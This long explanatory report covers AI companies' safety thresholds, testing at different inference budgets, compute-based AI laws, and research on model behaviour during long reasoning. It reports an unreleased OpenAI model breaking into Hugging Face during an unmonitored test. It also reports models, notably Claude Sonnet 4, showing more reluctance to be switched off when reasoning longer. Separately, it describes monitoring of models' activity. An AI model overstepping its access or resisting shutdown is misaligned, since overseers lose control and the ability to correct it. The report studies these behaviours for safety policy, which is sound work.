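AI companies have safety policies to keep criminals and hostile states from using their models for serious harm. Each policy sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company requires extra safeguards. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the release of o1.

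### What the thresholds say

Anthropic's original scale consisted of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic dropped this structure in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

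Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds instead. A model crosses one of them if it can

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons,
- replace the rare experts a team would need to develop new ones,
- plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe, because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems, or
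- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including those that develop AI.

For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the industry standard if other companies don't. The policy still uses the old name in "ASL-3 protections", which include software that blocks dangerous requests, as well as rewards for people who find ways around it.

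OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

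In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's chain of thought whenever the model worked as an agent. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating.

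Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels (CCLs), the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) has CCLs for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research. It adds a lower tier, tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Each CCL has an alert threshold below it. When a model reaches it, staff assess how close the model is to the CCL and plan a response. If the model reaches a CCL for misuse, Google may release it only after an internal body has accepted a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

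### How little the policies say about budgets

None of these thresholds comes with a testing budget in tokens or dollars. Google DeepMind comes closest. Its evaluators "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems that people will probably build from a model, but it doesn't define "appropriate". It admits that outsiders may work much harder to bring out a dangerous ability than Google works to test for it. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's framework for including hardly anything about the evaluations.

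Two thresholds for automated research do include a cost limit. Anthropic's applies if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5" of the human cost. Google's applies if AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same total cost as the people. A system that did all this work at three times the human cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's. At 60 times the human cost, it would cross neither. But if prices fall 13-fold per year, Roodman's average, that system would be within Anthropic's limit after about a year.

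Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons also implies a budget, because it assumes a team with millions of dollars. It doesn't specify how much of that money the team would spend on inference.

Tests are much cheaper than that. According to Brown, evaluators typically spend less than $100 on inference, while a state could easily spend $10 million, which is 100,000 times as much. If a dangerous ability improved by only 5 points with each tenfold increase in spending, a $100 test would understate what the state could do by 25 points.

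Google relies on a "safety buffer" between the alert threshold and the CCL. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the CCL. The buffer allows for progress from one model to the next, but a user can also get better performance from an existing model by spending more on inference.

### A release without a model card

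Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models reason for longer. Google released an earlier version in August 2025 with a separate safety document, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025). In November, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) described Deep Think as an optional setting of the new model. Google promised in its launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, that safety testers would get the mode before subscribers did.

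Google released a major upgrade on 12 February 2026, a date that 9to5Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think gets ‘major upgrade’ aimed at practical applications* (2026) confirms. It was available to subscribers of the Google AI Ultra plan and to selected researchers and companies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* compares its scores with those of Gemini 3 Pro:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Upgraded Deep Think |
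|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 31.1% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 37.5% | 48.4% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 14.3% | 81.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 2512 | 3455 |

Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, contained no safety results and came with no new model card. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called it "nuts" to skip the model card after such a jump in ability. He also worried that companies have an incentive to publish nothing, because disclosing risks attracts criticism they may otherwise escape. British lawmakers had already accused Google of a breach of trust in August 2025 over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

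*Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a blog post from that month, summarizes Google's reply. After correcting its first statement, Google said that its framework did not require new tests for the upgrade, but that it had run some anyway and would publish the results soon. They appeared later in February in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which reports that a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode" found the model had not reached any Critical Capability Level (CCL).

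The model had passed the alert threshold for hacking, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it. When Google accounted for the cost of inference, the model did "considerably worse" with Deep Think than without it. Even at high levels of inference, Deep Think did not appear to make the model more capable.

Adjusting for cost makes sense for a criminal with a small budget, but for a state only the unadjusted result matters. The card doesn't specify whether "high levels of inference" meant $100 per task or $100,000. It also reports gains on a set of AI research tasks, where Deep Think averaged 1.27 times the human baseline, against 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, Deep Think cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution ran in 94.

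The upgrade turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a new model that Google had not yet announced on 12 February. Without Deep Think, 3.1 Pro scores 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2. The new model accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points that separate the upgrade from Gemini 3 Pro, and Deep Think accounts for the other 7.5. Judging by this benchmark, Google had mostly released a better model under an existing product name, which makes the missing model card harder to defend.

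The April version of Google's framework may not prevent a similar case. It requires a new assessment of a later version of a model only if performance has increased materially and Google believes the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google checks for such increases when it finishes a round of further training. A mode that only lets an existing model think for longer involves no training, so Google might not check it.

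### Brown's defence and the critics' reply

When people still thought the upgrade was only a better scaffold around Gemini 3 Pro, Brown argued that Google's critics were missing the point. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes him as saying that anyone willing to build a scaffold that used even more inference could already get abilities far beyond Deep Think's. He thought the mistake was testing models without considering the budget. If evaluators had asked what Gemini 3 Pro could do with $1,000 and a very good scaffold, he argued, Deep Think would have changed little, except to give casual users easier access to a good scaffold.

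Brown developed the argument in an essay in June and discussed it on No Priors. He declined to say whether companies should release such models anyway. His criticism applies to OpenAI's framework as much as to Google's.

The blog post replies that Google needed to run tests in either case. If its scaffold was no better than what others could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a comparable scaffold in November. If it was better, the new system needed its own tests. The post also argues that much of the effort in using more inference goes into working out how to do it, so a product that does this for the user makes an attack easier.

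Suppose building a good scaffold takes $50,000 of skilled work, and each run then costs $1,000. An attacker who needs one run pays $51,000 without the product and $1,000 with it. An attacker who needs a thousand runs pays $1,050 per run without the product and $1,000 with it, a saving of only about 5%. Brown's argument therefore works for a well-funded state, but much less well for an amateur with one target.

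When Google DeepMind judges the risk of a release, its framework allows it to consider whether other public models already offer the same ability, which is Brown's point. It may also consider how many people will have access, since a small private release can be much less risky than a large public one.

### Projecting from cheap runs

Brown wants companies to publish performance as a curve against tokens, cost or time. In the abstract for a 2026 conference talk, he also proposes that preparedness frameworks take "realistic high-compute use" into account. Safety evaluators would test a model at several budgets they can afford and extrapolate the results to a serious attacker's budget.

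Testing directly at the attacker's budget is too expensive, because a thousand test runs at $10 million each would cost $10 billion. The table gives a made-up example of a cheaper plan, which spends $100,000 on test runs at each of three budgets. The standard error is the typical error due to chance.

| Budget per run | Runs | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1,000 | 20% | 1.3 points |
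| $1,000 | 100 | 30% | 4.6 points |
| $10,000 | 10 | 40% | 15.5 points |

The success rate rises by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in budget. A straight line through these results predicts 70% at $10 million, three tenfold increases beyond the largest budget tested. But if the fit gives more weight to the more precise results, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 100%. Ten times as many runs at every budget would narrow it to about 57% to 83%. All the runs together would then cost $3 million, still only 0.03% of the cost of direct testing.

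The interval can determine whether a company has to add safeguards. OpenAI added them to Astra when it could no longer rule out the Critical level. Suppose another company follows the same rule and sets its threshold at a 90% success rate on a budget of $10 million. It would have to add safeguards after the $300,000 test, because 90% is within that test's interval, but not after the $3 million test. A company that has to state its uncertainty therefore has a reason to pay for better tests.

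Expensive tests also give a company time to prepare. Brown suggests an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, though at Roodman's average rate the same drop in price would take about three and a half years.

A system's performance is harder to project for longer runs than for larger budgets. Brown told No Priors that when OpenAI released "/goal", a command that lets an agent keep working towards a goal, people took a week to realize how important it was because their first long runs took that long. A company could delay a release to allow longer tests, but competition discourages this. Brown also said there was still little research on projecting the results of long runs from shorter ones, and suggested it as a topic for an academic paper.

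### When a fitted curve misleads

A fitted curve can overestimate future performance if gains are about to level off. In an early example from Brown's slides, Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, improved from 33.6% to 50.3% on a benchmark when it generated many answers and chose the most common one. The method stops helping before 100 answers. Someone who assumed that going from 100 to 10,000 answers would add another 16.7 points would predict a score of 67%, but the real score would stay near 50%.

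For safety, it is worse if a curve predicts too little. This can happen with a long attack in which every step has to succeed. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the model's chance of completing each one rises from 50% at $100 by 10 points with each tenfold increase in budget:

| Budget | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | 60% | 0.6% |
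| $10,000 | 70% | 2.8% |
| $100,000 | 80% | 11% |
| $1 million | 90% | 35% |

An evaluator who fitted a straight line to the full attack's success rate at the first three budgets would predict about 5% at $1 million, but the true rate is 35%. In a test with 100 runs at $100, the evaluator would probably see no complete attack. The success rate for single steps rises steadily, so an evaluator who recorded it could predict the 35%. AISI's range The Last Ones is a real example, since a curve fitted to complete attacks would have stayed at zero up to 30 million tokens.

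Counting steps has its own weakness, because a model may be unable to do one of the steps at any budget. Brown gave a possible example on the No Priors podcast. Models made the poker algorithms from his doctoral research about a thousand times faster, but they failed to invent a better algorithm than any published one, even with a lot of time. He thought a more constrained scaffold might eventually produce one at great cost. A curve for speeding up existing algorithms would not have predicted this failure, and a better scaffold might raise a flat curve for inventing new ones.

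An evaluator can catch some of these errors by predicting the result at a larger budget and checking it with a few runs. In the ten-step example, twenty runs at $100,000 each would cost $2 million and produce two complete attacks on average, while the straight-line prediction is fewer than one. That difference is too small to be conclusive but would justify further testing. The check still can't reveal an ability that first appears at $1 million per run.

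### Who publishes results by budget

Independent evaluators have adopted Brown's approach more readily than companies have. AISI publishes graphs of performance against tokens, and METR publishes graphs of performance against spending. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-2, reports the cost per task alongside each score. *Gemini Takes the Lead* quotes scores of 77.1% at $0.96 per task for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69.2% at $3.47 for Claude Opus 4.6.

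Companies publish such curves mostly to demonstrate useful abilities, as OpenAI did for the unit distance problem. Google's model card compares hacking results with and without Deep Think and mentions cost, but gives no curve. Google's table of Deep Think scores compares it with rival models at their highest effort settings, but doesn't list how much was spent running any of them. Every company publishes a grid of single scores, so people expect one. Brown said that when he asks for curves, researchers generally agree with him but cite this expectation.

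OpenAI may change its policy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced on 18 August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework because the text, mostly written in 2023, no longer fitted its systems. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

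OpenAI now runs software that checks the model's internal activity at every token and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Since 7 August, it has used this software on all of Astra's inference that involves tools. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing, or $2 million on a $10 million run. It can catch a dangerous ability that no test at a smaller budget revealed. But OpenAI requires it in reinforcement learning only for models at least as capable as Sol, so it still has to judge correctly how capable a model is.

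## Rules based on training compute

A law has to define in advance which models it covers, whereas a company can test a model before deciding what safeguards it needs. Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly defined coverage by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. That number doesn't depend on how long the finished model works on a task, so very long inference could make these rules less reliable.

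### Why laws count operations

The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. Developers of a large transformer can estimate the total before training starts. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

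Larger models trained on more data have generally been more capable, so total training compute gives a rough idea of what a model can do. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the best approach for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

California's law also shows why legislators like training compute thresholds. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The agency should favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they begin training, and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on how long customers run a model could not be applied before training, and outsiders probably could not verify it.

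| Rule | Training compute | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Over 10²³ | The model probably counts as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | The law presumes "high impact capabilities", which bring extra safety duties |
| California and New York | Over 10²⁶ | The developer must publish information about the model, with further duties if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
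| MIRI's proposal | Over 10²² | The developer must declare the training run, get approval and accept oversight |
| MIRI's proposal | Over 10²³ in post-training | Ban |
| MIRI's proposal | Over 10²⁴ | Ban |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the lower EU figure, and its *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, gives the higher one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that New York uses California's two numbers. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first state law to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The audits start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which describes the three state laws as largely harmonized. The state laws may not last, because a federal bill described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan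 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would override state AI laws for three years.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until people can develop it safely. Its ban would start at a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's extra duties, which is a hundredth of California's threshold.

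The EU's compute threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Both make training cheaper. Long inference creates a different problem, because it can change what a model does after training ends.

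### More inference for the same model

Toby Ord set out this problem in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He distinguishes inference at deployment, when customers use the finished model, from inference during training, when a company runs a model at length to improve its next one.

For deployment, he uses a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training + 0.7 × orders of inference

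Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference. The rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations. Its training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold, but it performs like a model above California's threshold.

Using the extra inference on every question would be far too expensive, but somebody who wants one dangerous result needs it for only one task. Ord conceded that many methods at the time plateaued, so most of a 100,000-fold increase might have been wasted on a GPT-4-level model, but he expected companies to raise those plateaus quickly.

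### Long inference as a source of training data

Inference during training could be a bigger challenge to the rules. A company could run a model for a long time on each problem, keep its best answers and train a new model to produce them quickly. The new model can be the same size as the old one and cost no more to run. If the company repeats the process, each new model starts from what its predecessor could do only with long inference.

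DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Its network suggested moves, a search program used those suggestions to look many moves ahead, and the developers trained the network to predict what the search would find. Ord reports that after 40 days the program was rated 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network was still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

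The writer Gwern made a similar argument about language models in a comment on the blog post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. He thought a model like o1 was largely meant to produce training data for its successor. Each problem it solves becomes a training example, and the company can delete the dead ends before training on it. In his view, search improves results immediately but soon stops helping unless a better model guides it, so a company should spend its compute on building that model.

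Nobody knows how far this works outside games. A game of Go has a clear winner, and software can check proofs and many programs, but a company that trains on its own model's essays has no comparable test. Ord lists other possible obstacles: progress might level off after a few rounds, each new model might need many more parameters, or the engineering might take years.

The EU's guidelines cover part of this process. If a developer trains on synthetic data that isn't public, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the rejected samples. A company that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. But it doesn't have to count the compute used to train a "parent" model whose knowledge it distils into a new one.

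Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and spends 10²⁴ more generating answers. If it trains a fresh model on those answers using another 8 × 10²⁴ operations, the new model's total is 9 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold. If it instead gives the old model another 2 × 10²⁴ operations of training on the same answers, the total is 11 × 10²⁴, above the threshold. The two models might be equally capable, but producing the one below the threshold took more computing, 17 × 10²⁴ operations including the old model's training.

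Even this partial count is difficult. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for the count to be removed. It argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and can't isolate the compute used to generate the parts they keep. The Commission's rule avoids some of that difficulty by also counting the compute used to generate discarded data. California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data, so a company could argue that the compute used to generate it doesn't count.

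Ord also worried that the EU's threshold would bring oversight only once a company deployed a model, leaving outsiders unaware of rapid progress inside the company. This worry is now weaker. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of expecting that it will. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company uses only internally. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

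### What an order of magnitude of training is worth

In August 2026 Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested the deployment argument in the MIRI study that found plateaus in every release period. He used public results that the testing company Artificial Analysis had collected on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. He sorted the runs into eight bands by token use and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then drew separate curves for different levels of training compute, which is only estimated for most closed models.

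Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that inference weakens training compute thresholds without making them useless, because the best performance still requires a lot of both training and inference compute.

He also estimated an exchange rate between the two. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with about 10²⁵ operations of training needed 111,300 tokens, and models with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his own numbers give

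log₁₀(1,600,000 / 111,300) = log₁₀(14.4) ≈ 1.16.

A difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude would be 25-fold, or 2.8 million tokens. Both values fit a 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute.

The corrected exchange rate of 1.16 slightly strengthens Ord's case, since his factor of 0.7 corresponds to a rate of about 1.4. At 1.16, his example model, trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the inference, would perform like one trained with nearly 3 × 10²⁷ operations, instead of about 6 × 10²⁶.

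Token counts also overstate the smaller model's inference compute, because it uses fewer operations per token. Under the standard recipe for efficient training, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third as many parameters. If the GPQA models followed that recipe, 14.4 times as many tokens would take about 4.5 times as many operations, or 0.66 orders of magnitude more. Developers often depart from the recipe, so this correction is rough, but it again favours Ord.

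A single exchange rate between training and inference compute may not apply to every task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger had nine times the training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as many points as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to have the advantage on harder tests. If that holds more widely, small models will catch up least on the difficult tasks that most worry regulators.

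Ruiloba Portilla's evidence on training data is weaker. Models have shrunk by about half every 15 months relative to the most efficient size for their training compute, which makes long inference cheaper. The cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's combined index also fell by a median factor of 73 per year. Another way of averaging the same trends gave a factor of 32,000, or 27 without one outlying group, so the rate is very uncertain. Cheap inference would help a company generate training data, but companies also want it to serve customers. He acknowledges that his data can't show whether any company is running Ord's loop.

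### Why only some curves flatten

The plateaus in the MIRI study seem to conflict with AISI's tests, in which many models were still improving at the largest budgets. Much of the conflict comes from the difference in budget size. The 1.6 million tokens on GPQA Diamond appear to be the total for the whole 198-question exam, or at most about 8,100 tokens per question, while AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for a single hacking task.

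Each band in the MIRI study's main curves also contains different models, so the curves don't show how one model's score changes as its budget grows. Some models use many tokens because the tasks are hard for them. Suppose one model scores 80% with short answers and a weaker one scores 75% with answers ten times as long. A line through the two points slopes downward, even if both models would do better with more time. The comparison of the two gpt-oss models avoids this problem, but it covers only the effort settings that OpenAI offers.

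The type of task also matters. Most of the MIRI study's benchmarks consist of short-answer questions, while agents that hack or program can check their work as they go. But task type can't explain the whole difference between the two studies' results, because both include Humanity's Last Exam, and AISI's models also improved on it with larger budgets. AISI's generous scoring may have increased that gain.

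The MIRI study therefore describes models at ordinary settings reasonably well, but it can't show where a determined user with a good scaffold would stop making progress. AISI's results are better evidence for that, but they don't establish an exchange rate between training and inference compute, because AISI tested recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic without comparing them by training compute. Nobody has shown whether a model trained with only 10²⁴ operations could make good use of 50 million tokens on one task, as Ord's example requires.

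### Other places to draw the line

A threshold on inference would cover very large searches such as OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, but not a capable model that finds something dangerous with little inference. A user could also avoid it by splitting the work between accounts. Regulators would have to monitor what customers do, which would be hard when someone runs an open model on private computers. As Ord points out, the existing rules are meant to identify dangerous objects, while a limit on inference would regulate particular uses.

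He suggests keeping 10²⁶ as the general threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long inference. That would cover the smaller reasoning models. But most developers now train their models to reason, so in practice the lower threshold would apply to nearly all models.

A threshold on total compute would count training and all later use. In Ord's rough figures, a GPT-4-level model trains on 10 trillion tokens, and its use overtakes its training after about ten billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Such a rule would cover a popular homework helper but might miss the Navier–Stokes search, which produced 130 billion tokens, about 1% of that training total. The developer also couldn't know the total compute when releasing the model.

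Rules that apply to companies rather than to individual models avoid some of these problems. A law that covered everything a large AI developer does would still apply if the developer moved computing from training to inference. California's law doesn't go that far, because its $500 million revenue test applies only to companies that also have a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies might stay just below either threshold. A revenue test also misses start-ups that have billions from investors but few customers, and criminals who run a stolen model. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

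Tested ability is closest to what regulators care about, and testing can catch a small model that becomes dangerous with long inference. The European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ operations, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. But a test misses abilities that appear only with more inference than the test allows, and it can't be run until the developer has trained the model. Someone also has to decide which of the many models to test.

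Training compute is still useful for deciding which models to test, provided the threshold leaves room for inference. Suppose lawmakers want to test every model that could perform like a 10²⁶ model when given 1,000 times the usual inference. At an exchange rate of 1.4, they would have to lower the threshold about 140-fold, to 7 × 10²³ operations. At 1.16, they would have to lower it to about 3 × 10²³. Both are close to the 10²³ threshold at which the EU considers a model general-purpose, so the rule would cover many models. Testing them all at large inference budgets would cost too much. Regulators could require short runs at two or three budgets for every model, and long runs only for those whose scores were still rising or already worryingly high.

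## How models behave over long reasoning and long tasks

Thresholds and laws mostly concern what a model can do. A model that can finish a week-long task may still lose track of it, take a harmful shortcut or drift towards a goal nobody set. Researchers know much less about such behaviour than about models' abilities, and most of their evidence about it comes from short tasks.

### When longer reasoning gives worse answers

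In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they think for longer. Standard arithmetic tests showed no such effect, so the researchers wrote their own. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds up to five distractions such as statements about probability or snippets of Python code, and then asks how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always 2.

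They tested nine models in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for a specified amount of reasoning, up to about 16,000 tokens. In the natural version, they had a model answer each question five times, with no instructions about length, and ranked the answers from shortest to longest.

Claude Opus 4 got nearly all the counting questions right with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to 85–90%, and to about 80% when the distractions were Python code. With five distractions, DeepSeek's R1 was right in 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest. OpenAI's o3 was less affected, and in the controlled version its accuracy on the Python questions rose with more reasoning.

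The models' written reasoning suggests that this happened because they tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which usually helps but was a mistake here. o3 instead struggled with trivial questions that resemble famous puzzles. In one example, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of n people share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. In the controlled version, o3 did better when extra distractions made the puzzle harder to recognize.

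Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlated by far the most strongly with the real grades, but as Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Showing it eight or sixteen students with their actual grades largely fixed this. That is mildly encouraging for long tasks in which an agent can regularly check its ideas against real results.

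The natural comparison probably exaggerates the harm from longer reasoning. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a hypothesis that short answers are often right because the model happened to start on the right path. Suppose a model starts well in 80% of its attempts and gets all of those right within 1,000 tokens. In the other 20% it starts badly, reasons for 5,000 tokens and recovers 30% of the time. Its short answers are then 100% correct and its long ones 30% correct, even though the extra reasoning only helped. The controlled comparison mostly avoids this problem, and R1 showed no comparable fall in accuracy on its counting questions. Opus 4's accuracy fell in both comparisons, which is better evidence that longer reasoning can do harm.

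### Questions about being switched off

Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of questions about safety. In one set, they typically told the model that its developers had built a better assistant and decided to unplug it, then asked whether it was okay with that. With more reasoning, the share of answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at about 71% for R1.

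Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny any wish to continue. With the largest reasoning budget, it often described a reluctance to stop, though it questioned whether the reluctance was real or simulated. Most of the other question sets showed flat or noisy trends, and an answer to a multiple-choice question is weak evidence of what a model would do if someone tried to shut it down. Still, an evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 only with short reasoning would have missed a 13-point change.

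Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly on 2026 models, and related results on newer models are mixed. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5.5's accuracy stayed between 59.1% and 59.8% at four depths of thinking, although the deepest used about twice as much compute as the lightest. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 clearly improved with more tokens when it had to find a sequence in a long text. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that overthinking began at around 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. Whether longer reasoning does harm therefore seems to depend on the model and the task. All these lengths are far shorter than the 50 million tokens that AISI allowed for one hacking task.

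### Consistent and erratic errors

An agent that fails the same way every time may be pursuing a wrong goal, while failures that follow no pattern are more like industrial accidents. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured which kind of failure becomes more common as models reason for longer.

Researchers gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average.

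error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

For example, suppose that the right answer is 10 and four models each answer four times:

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 10, 16, 10, 16 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 9, 11, 9, 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

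The model that answers 9 and 11 is by far the most accurate, yet its error-incoherence is 100%, because the measure reflects the kind of errors a model makes, not their size.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this split to multiple-choice exams, safety questions and software repairs, with at least 30 runs per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. On every task, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, so they compared runs on the same question. On a science exam and on the software repairs, runs longer than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones but about the same accuracy.

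When Hägele and colleagues asked the models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so length itself may not be what makes errors erratic. When a model reasons for unusually long without being asked to, the length may instead be a symptom of trouble, which an operator could use as a warning. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a further explanation, which is that a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. In that case, the link between length and erratic errors would come from the questions, whichever model answered them.

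Averaging several runs makes errors more consistent, because the average of E independent runs has 1/E of the variance and the same bias. For the model that answers 10 and 16, averaging four runs would reduce the variance from 9 to 2.25 and the error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect with groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini. An agent usually can't do this with actions such as sending an email, which can't be repeated and averaged.

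The study's conclusions about larger models are more doubtful. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly more erratic errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues separately trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. From these and other results, the researchers suggested that failures of advanced AI are less likely to come from consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

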